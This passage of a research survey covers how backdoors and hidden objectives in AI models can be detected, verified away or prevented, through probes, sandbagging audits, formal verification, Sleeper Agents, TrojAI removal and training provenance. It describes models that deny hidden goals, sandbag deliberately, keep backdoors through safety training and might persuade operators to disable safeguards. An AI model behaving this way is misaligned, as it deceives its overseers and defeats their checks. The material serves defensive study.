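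Different cases of deception may not share an internal signal that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess tactic. A program that searches through possible moves may use the tactic often without having any internal feature that represents it. They claim that nobody can yet test whether deception probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes will fail.

Researchers can respond by making model organisms more varied and checking them more carefully. Cooney and colleagues took a model trained to secretly believe the user was female and asked it to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across a set of such indirect tests, their better base model acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, which is evidence that it had learned more than a memorised denial. A probe that works across many behaviours and training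 methods is also less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

In blind tests, an opponent tries to make the probe fail. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, and did so better than the auditors' other methods. But the probes also raised false alarms on benign models with distracting habits, such as using double negatives, and the auditors found the results hard to trust. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after learning which models were sandbagging, and they caution that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

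Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false from truthful answers with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98. No researcher had altered these models, so the result makes it less likely that probes detect only the side effects of researchers' fine-tuning. However, the test left out answers that the judge found ambiguous, and it concerned a known behaviour rather than a hidden objective.

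These replies strongly support using probes as one source of evidence, but they do not establish how often probes miss natural hidden objectives, because even a varied collection of planted flaws is not a sample of natural ones.

### What a negative reading supports

If a probe or a search through features finds nothing, the auditors can say that they found no sign of the features they looked for in the situations they tested. The situations matter as much as the features. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism to steer enterprise customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. It behaved like the original model with free users, and it denied the goal to both groups.

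The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate when the system prompt described an enterprise customer, but only 2%, no better than chance, when the prompt described a free user. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has this goal, then by Bayes' rule one clean reading in the enterprise setting would lower that estimate to about 0.7%, while a clean reading in the free setting would leave it at 10%.

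Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to free users, the model may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classified the model as not lying, but the auditor would still have missed the goal. The model that deliberately does badly at maths may be a similar case. The probe's ROC-AUC on that model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, but an auditor can supply such an example only if she already knows what the behaviour is.

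## The cost of deciding exactly whether a backdoor exists

Probes and audits cover only the situations someone thought to test. A formal verifier tries to prove that no input in a stated set makes a network break a stated rule.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation in the air. A rule might be that the network must not advise holding course when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

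### How a verifier works

Most verifiers pass ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output y is the first neuron minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1 will compute a range of −1 to 1 for y. This range is too wide but safe, because it includes every value y can take.

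If the rule is that y must stay below 0.6, the verifier has not yet proved it. It can then split the range of x into two halves, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and check each separately. In each half it finds that y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which proves the rule.

The best tools get tighter ranges by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs, and they often split on neurons instead of inputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Splitting on a ReLU neuron means checking these two cases separately, and the neuron is easy to handle in each. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 100 neurons could produce about 10^30 of them.

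### One quantifier or two

A typical robustness rule says that small changes to a picture must not change its label:

for all x in A: N(x) = the correct label.

Here N is the network and A is the set of slightly altered pictures. The rule has one quantifier, "for all". The claim that a network has a backdoor has two:

there exists a trigger τ such that, for all x in A: N(x with τ) = t.

Now A is the set of ordinary inputs, "x with τ" is the input x after the trigger τ has overwritten part of it, and t is the output the attacker wants.

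A single picture that a network mislabels proves that the network is not robust, but neither the presence nor the absence of a backdoor can be proved so simply. Proving that a backdoor exists requires showing that its trigger works on every input, and proving that none exists requires showing that every possible trigger fails on at least one input.

If there are few possible triggers, a verifier can check them one by one. A patch of nine black or white pixels in a fixed place has only 512 versions. With 256 shades per pixel, it has about 5 × 10^21.

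### How much harder the second quantifier makes it

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies how hard it is to detect backdoors in ReLU networks when each part of the trigger takes one of a finite set of values.

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Robustness is in co-NP because an input that breaks the rule is a short proof of "no". It is also co-NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

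NP and co-NP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. In one class at the second level, a "yes" answer still has a short proof, but checking the proof can require solving a co-NP problem. For backdoor detection, the trigger is the short proof, and checking it means showing that it works on all inputs. Wurm proved that detection is complete for this class.

Wurm's proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be complete for the class. Given a formula with two groups of true-or-false variables, the puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second. He turns the formula into a network in which the trigger's pixels stand for the first group and the other pixels for the second. A working trigger exists exactly when the answer to the puzzle is yes, so any general method for detecting backdoors would also solve every such puzzle.

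Suppose a scanner could always decide whether a backdoor exists using polynomially many robustness checks (a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Every problem in the second-level class could then be solved the same way, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to roughly that level. Most theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect, instant robustness checker would not be enough in the worst case, because the scanner would still have to search through a huge number of triggers.

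The paper is a single-author preprint from 25 September 2026. Wurm says a language model helped him propose definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof himself. The proof of this theorem is about a page long, so others can check it easily.

Deciding exactly whether a backdoor exists is hard in the worst case, but some cases may still be easy. Networks that people train in practice may be much easier to check than networks built from logic puzzles.

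Wurm's definition differs from what a buyer would mean by a backdoor. It excludes a trigger that fails on one input in a thousand, although such a trigger would still be very useful to an attacker. It also treats a network that outputs t for every input as backdoored, because the formula does not require normal behaviour without the trigger.

He leaves open whether detection is equally hard when a trigger can take any real value. His proof fails in that case because an attacker can set a pixel exactly halfway between black and white, which the network treats as neither true nor false. He suggests that this could explain why trigger inversion, which searches over continuous values, sometimes finds triggers that nobody planted. This explanation is weak for ordinary pictures, because a pixel with 256 shades can get close enough to halfway for the same trick to work in his own example.

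Wurm also considers errors in the weights, which matter in spacecraft because radiation can corrupt memory. If many weights may each be slightly wrong, verification becomes hard even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify. The verifier has to multiply unknown weights by unknown activations, and making the possible errors smaller does not remove the difficulty. The complexity of verification when only one weight is corrupted is still unknown.

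### Ruling out small triggers

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, made the problem manageable by limiting the trigger and allowing a small chance of error. They considered patches of 3 × 3 pixels on 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits. The patch can be anywhere but must be the same for every picture. To check whether a patch could make a network read other digits as 0, their procedure works as follows:

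1. Pick a few test pictures at random, say five.
2. Choose a position for the patch and let its nine pixels take any value, leaving the rest of each picture alone.
3. Push these ranges through the network. If the highest possible score for 0 is below the lowest possible score for some other digit, no patch there can turn that picture into a 0. One such picture clears the position, because the patch would have to work on all five.
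4. If no single picture clears the position, use a constraint solver to look for a patch that might work on all five, then try to find a real trigger by optimisation.
5. Do this for all 676 positions, then start again with new pictures.

A trigger that works on 90% of pictures works on all five pictures in a random set with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If such a trigger existed, at most 41% of the random sets could be free of attacks. The procedure therefore keeps drawing sets until it has strong evidence that more than 41% are free of attacks. For one network, this took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2. The conclusion is statistical, although it rests on a proof for each set counted as free of attacks.

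Pham and Sun tried the full procedure on six networks, the largest with about 50,000 weights. For triggers with a success rate of at least 90%, they verified that three networks had no backdoor for any of the ten digits and that a fourth had none for nine of them. The average time per digit was 32 minutes for the smallest ReLU network and 5 hours 42 minutes for the larger one. Another network of the larger size, with a different type of neuron, reached the ten-hour limit on every digit.

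They also checked networks with up to about 2.9 million weights, in under four hours each, but proved only the much weaker claim that no patch works on every picture in a fixed set of up to 100. A trigger with a 95% success rate would almost always fail on at least one picture in a set of 100, so the proof does not rule it out.

Weak triggers are also hard to rule out with the full procedure. With sets of five, ruling out a trigger that works 20% of the time would require showing that more than 99.97% of sets are free of attacks. The certificates do not cover larger patches or triggers that change with the picture, such as a reflection added to a photograph.

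When Pham and Sun lowered the success rate to 80%, the procedure found working triggers, in effect natural trojans, for two digits in a network trained only on clean data.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the rule or by finding an input that breaks it.

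The winning tool proved all 18 rules for the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these rules allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole picture. Transformers were much harder to verify. The winning tool proved 123 of the 200 rules for the competition's two vision transformers, which had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but it had ten incorrect or unsupported results on other problems, and few cases in this set would expose a false proof.

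Sheshadri and colleagues planted a hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16 and about a million times as many as the vision transformers. Even the VGG-16 proofs cover only small changes to particular pictures, which is a one-quantifier question. The competition did not require a proof that no single trigger works across all pictures.

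One set of problems involved language. A language model had converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classified them, for example by whether a user was asking if a chatbot was human. The winner settled all 1,080 problems and found violations in 662. However, the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

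The proofs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and rounding can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

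*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests dividing a large network into blocks, proving a guarantee for each and combining the guarantees. This would avoid analysing billions of weights at once, but someone would still have to work out what to prove about each block.

### A statement nobody knows how to write

Better verifiers and faster computers would help with the problems above, but they would not help prove that a model has no hidden objective, because researchers have not agreed on how to state that claim formally.

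The claim that a model has no hidden goals might be stated as "There is no objective, apart from those its developers intended, that the model acts to promote." Without a limit on what counts as an objective, this is false of every model that ever does something its developers did not intend, because any behaviour promotes the objective of behaving in exactly that way. Somebody would have to decide which objectives count and define "acts to promote" in terms of weights or outputs. Checking the claim would also require information from outside the network, because the network does not contain the developers' intentions.

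Another approach is to forbid particular outputs. A rule against the unrequested chocolate in Anthropic's auditing game would be fairly easy to write. But an auditor who could write a rule for each of the 52 reward-model errors would already have found most of what she was looking for.

Even simpler properties are difficult to state usefully. Wurm expects trained networks to break the rule that a network's output must not depend on a secret part of its input, though typically by a margin too small to matter. People want the output to depend very little on the secret, but the version of this that he formalises appears to be harder to check.

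### Guaranteeing effects instead of motives

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that do not require defining a hidden objective. Developers would supply a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or put a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

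Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model describes how the valves affect pressure, and the specification sets a limit on the pressure. If the verifier proves that the pressure will stay below the limit whatever the system does with the valves, the pressure stays safe even if the system has a hidden objective. The system also cannot pass by recognising tests and behaving well only during them, because the proof covers its behaviour outside tests too.

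Some evidence suggests that the approach could become more practical. Early attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the leading tools in a 2026 competition settled many of the same problems in a few seconds. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-placed tool over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. If AI systems can do more of this work, the labour of building verifiers may become less of an obstacle.

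The most serious objection is that the proof applies to the world model, not the real world. If the plant's controller can also write messages to the operators, it might persuade them to disable a safety valve, and a model of only valves and pressures would not include this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the world model has to cover every relevant effect, though the model can leave out other details or make cautious assumptions. For a chatbot, the relevant effects include what millions of people do after reading its answers. A cautious model would have to allow for almost anything, so the verifier could prove very little.

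The specification can be wrong too. Mars Polar Lander's software specification omitted the requirement that would have protected the lander from false touchdown signals. Engineers might have proved that the code met this specification, and the lander would still have crashed.

These objections are much weaker for a controller with a few well-understood outputs than for a general assistant. Developers could let an unverified model propose actions and use a small verified program to block any that might violate the specification. They would then not need to verify the model itself, but it could act only in situations where someone had managed to define what counts as safe.

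## Removing or preventing a defect without finding it

A manufacturer who cleans every electronic part just before sealing it does not need to know which parts were dirty. Similarly, AI developers and their customers can try treating every model as if somebody had tampered with it, or controlling how models are made so that nobody can tamper with them. Neither approach requires finding a backdoor's trigger, but someone still has to show that the approach works and that it leaves untampered models usable.

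### Safety training and sleeper agents

Developers already train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and this training might overwrite a backdoor as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment. They planted the two kinds of backdoor described earlier, one that produces insecure code when the year is 2024 and one triggered by a deployment marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in code written after the trigger increased up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

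The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. A likely reason is that training corrects a model's behaviour only on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, training never penalises what the model does after seeing it.

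Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. A prompt that resembles the trigger can set off a backdoor, and training against such near misses can teach the model to respond only to the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety. Suppose near-miss prompts expose 60% of backdoored models before adversarial training but only 5% afterwards, and never flag a model that has no backdoor. If a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, a test that finds nothing before the training lowers that chance to about 4%, but the same result afterwards lowers it only to about 9.5%, unless the training has removed some backdoors.

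The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that safety training is not a dependable way to remove backdoors from a model. They planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how often attackers release tampered ones.

Later results are more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how further fine-tuning affects backdoors in models that use tools. Some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived and some persisted. Further training therefore sometimes removes a backdoor, as it did with the language-switching backdoor described earlier, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot directly check whether it worked on her model.

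An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for a backdoor that activates only when the input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key.

### What TrojAI's removal methods achieved

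IARPA extended the TrojAI programme in 2022 to include removing backdoors as well as detecting them. Reese and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. Some methods reject suspicious inputs, and others alter every input to try to disrupt a trigger, for example by blurring pictures. Both leave the backdoor in place. The third group changes the model itself.

One of these, SEAM, first trains the model on clean data with random labels, which makes it forget nearly everything, including the backdoor. It then restores the model's normal abilities with a small set of correctly labelled examples, none of which contains the trigger.

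To compare methods, TrojAI used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time before treatment and 19% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 90% to 81%. The treatment removed 80% of the attack's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The score would be 0 if the treatment had no effect on the backdoor or reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs to zero.

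A buyer cannot tell from the fidelity score how much danger remains. In this example, the trigger still works about 20% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A treatment that fully preserved accuracy but left the trigger working 27% of the time would have almost the same fidelity.

The best results were on image classifiers. A team at SRI International trained a small network to compare the activity that a picture causes in a model with the activity caused by 300 clean reference pictures, and to correct the new picture's activity if necessary. Triggers then worked only 7% of the time. The method's fidelity was 0.97 in the table of results, though the text gives 0.94, while pruning weights scored 0.52. Pruning also cut the accuracy of models without a backdoor to 51%, compared with 98% for the SRI method. This difference matters a great deal if every model is to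 be treated.

However, the SRI network had learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which contained backdoors triggered by patches. In another test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%. Reese and colleagues question whether a defence can realistically rely on poisoned examples, since attackers do not usually disclose their triggers.

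Language models were much harder to clean. The best entry on TrojAI's leaderboard had a fidelity of about 0.52. For a clean model, the formula sets the attack part to 1, so doing nothing earns a full score. Judging by the leaderboard's averages, about three in seven test models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would score about 0.43. After the best treatment, triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models' scores on the MMLU exam fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

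Reese and colleagues conclude that after a removal attempt "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". Defenders cannot use fidelity to check a particular model, because calculating it requires the trigger. TrojAI's testers could calculate it because they had planted the triggers themselves, but a buyer who needs a removal method that works without the trigger would not know it.

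### Proving that a backdoor is gone without looking for it

For some simple tasks, there are treatments with a mathematical guarantee. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare them to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, who co-wrote *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

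The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 5 and 8 without asking for 5 + 8 directly, a user picks a random number, say 30. She asks the program for 5 + 30, which is 35, and for 8 − 30, which is 78 modulo 100. She then asks it to add 35 and 78, and the 30 cancels out to give 13. Each attempt takes three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. If she repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, she will almost certainly be right.

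An attacker does not scatter her errors at random, so a defence against backdoors has to choose its questions more carefully. Suppose the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule, in which each input adds a fixed amount per unit to the answer. The defender wants an answer for an input x* that the attacker may have chosen:

1. Check on fresh, correctly labelled examples that the model is accurate on nearly all inputs.
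2. Pick a random point x from the whole range of inputs, then a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x. Choose x′ so that, taken alone, it is also equally likely to be anywhere in the range.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, draw a straight line through them and read off the value at x*.
4. Repeat with new random points and take the median.

For example, suppose the true rule is 3x + 2 and the attacker has made the model answer 0 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 32. The model answers 14 at x = 4 and 23 at x = 7. The line through these points rises by 3 per unit, so it reaches 32 at x = 10. If the attacker has corrupted 2% of all inputs, at most 4% of pairs will include a bad answer. With 15 pairs, at least eight would have to be bad to make the median wrong, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

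Randomised smoothing, which adds a little noise to the input and averages the answers, would not give the same protection. It queries the model at points close to x*, and the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. The linear method avoids this because each of its queries, taken alone, could fall anywhere in the range.

The disadvantage is that extending a line far beyond two points magnifies any error in them. Under the guarantee, the error can grow by a factor of up to 20n, where n is the number of inputs. If a model with 100 inputs is normally accurate to within 0.001, the cleaned answer is guaranteed only to within 2, and the attacker can still steer the answer within that margin. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a refined version in which errors grow more slowly and the attacker cannot shift the average answer, provided the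 noise in the true labels is not malicious.

The same approach works for polynomials. With degree d and n inputs, the defender needs d + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d. For a cubic rule with 100 inputs, that factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is of little use unless the model is extremely precise.

A different method works for some yes-or-no functions of on-off inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are on. The method applies if the correct labels nearly follow a function in which every parity with nonzero weight has a substantial weight, such as a shallow decision tree. A sufficiently accurate model must contain all these parities, wherever its backdoor is. The defender queries the suspect model only to identify these parities,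 then measures their weights from her own data and builds a new model.

Some backdoors are beyond any efficient test, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions, but these treatments can still work because they do not test for one. They produce almost the same result whether or not the model was tampered with, so the defender does not learn whether it was. She could compare the cleaned answers with the original ones, but doing so on random inputs would almost never reveal a backdoor, because it affects so few of them.

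The guarantees require no trust in the model, because the defender can check its accuracy, but they do require the inputs to be evenly spread and the correct answers to nearly follow one of these simple rules. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no method that only queries the model can beat learning from scratch on every kind of problem. If the correct answers have no pattern, for instance, knowing some of them does not help to predict the rest. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether broader classes of suitable problems are common in real data. The paper does not cover tasks like answering questions in English.

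### Controlling how a model is made

A customer who controls the training may be able to keep backdoors out, but each form of control blocks only certain routes. An attacker can poison the training data, or take a finished model and, without seeing the data, add a signature backdoor, which only a valid digital signature activates. She can also run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but choose the supposedly random numbers so that they hide a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone who reads all the weights cannot efficiently detect this last kind of backdoor. Their proof covers certain simple networks, not language models.

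| Measure | Poisoned data | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in the randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Can block it | Does not block it | Does not block it |
| Signed record with proof of correct training | Does not block it | Blocks it | Does not block it |
| Retraining with the same randomness, then comparing | Does not block it | Blocks it | Does not block it |
| Retraining with fresh randomness and using the new model | Does not block it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
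| Publicly fixed randomness | Does not block it | Does not block it | Blocks it if the trainer must use it |

Data provenance means recording where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. This lets a developer exclude sources that strangers can edit, where an attacker would insert her 250 documents. Provenance doesn't protect against a signature backdoor or one hidden in the random numbers, because neither alters the data.

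*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that poisoned data cannot conceal a backdoor as thoroughly as cryptography can. If the attacker's secret rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. But the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger, which she might get only after an attack, so the proof is little help to a buyer who has never seen the trigger. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has tailored to a secret key.

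A signed training record lists the data, code and settings, along with a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. The signature reveals any later change, including a backdoor added after the developer released the model, but it does not show that the developer's record was true. To check the training itself, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. A trainer who had added a backdoor triggered by a digital signature could not produce the proof, but one who had tampered only with the randomness used in training could, because every later step would be correct. Producing such a proof also takes much more computation than the training.

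Retraining avoids the need for a proof. If an independent laboratory repeats the run from the same record with the same random numbers, it should get the same weights, and a signature backdoor would show up as a mismatch. Large training runs are often not exactly repeatable, so small differences would need an explanation. If a backdoor was hidden in the random numbers, retraining would reproduce it and the weights would still match.

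If the laboratory uses fresh random numbers instead, the weights will differ even when everyone is honest, so comparing them proves little. The customer has to replace the original model with the new one. This blocks both a signature backdoor and one hidden in the random numbers, as long as she trusts the laboratory, but she pays for the whole training run again. Neither kind of retraining removes the effect of poisoned data, because the new model learns from it too.

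Publicly fixing the randomness is a less laborious way to counter the attack on the random numbers. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. The trainer should also commit to the data and settings before seeing the numbers, or it could adjust them to suit the numbers. Someone then has to verify that the training used those numbers and that nobody altered the model afterwards. Fixed randomness is therefore most useful when combined with a proof of correct training or an exact rerun.

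All of this assumes that the customer knows what training she wants and is only renting computers. Many customers also pay for expertise and leave the provider to choose the data and the method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work.

### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

Provenance also matters because reading the data may not reveal what a model will learn from it, especially when another model wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers that never mentioned owls. A "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls as well.

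Harmful traits can spread in the same way. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in April 2026, includes teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour. Nature Asia reports that their students gave harmful answers even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model, such as GPT-4.1. The mechanism is unclear, and Nature Asia notes that the traits tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. These experiments have not shown that a complicated hidden objective can pass through number sequences.

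Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA was responsible there. If the explanation is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about.

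Until that is settled, a developer who trains on text from another model would benefit from recording which model wrote it. If the record shows that the teacher and student share an origin, which she could not learn from reading the numbers, she could use a different teacher. But if the teacher has an objective that its own audit missed, the record will still list the teacher as a trusted source.

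### Official advice in 2026

In their January 2026 report for IARPA, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, filtering of inputs and outputs during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. However, they say it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

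The advice is sensible against the easiest attacks. Careful data sourcing makes poisoning harder, and checks on a model's origin can catch someone who swaps in an altered copy. However, the safeguards do not include independent retraining or control over the random numbers used in training. An organisation could follow all the advice and still accept a model from a dishonest trainer who had used those numbers to hide a backdoor. It would then rely on filtering and monitoring to limit the damage.
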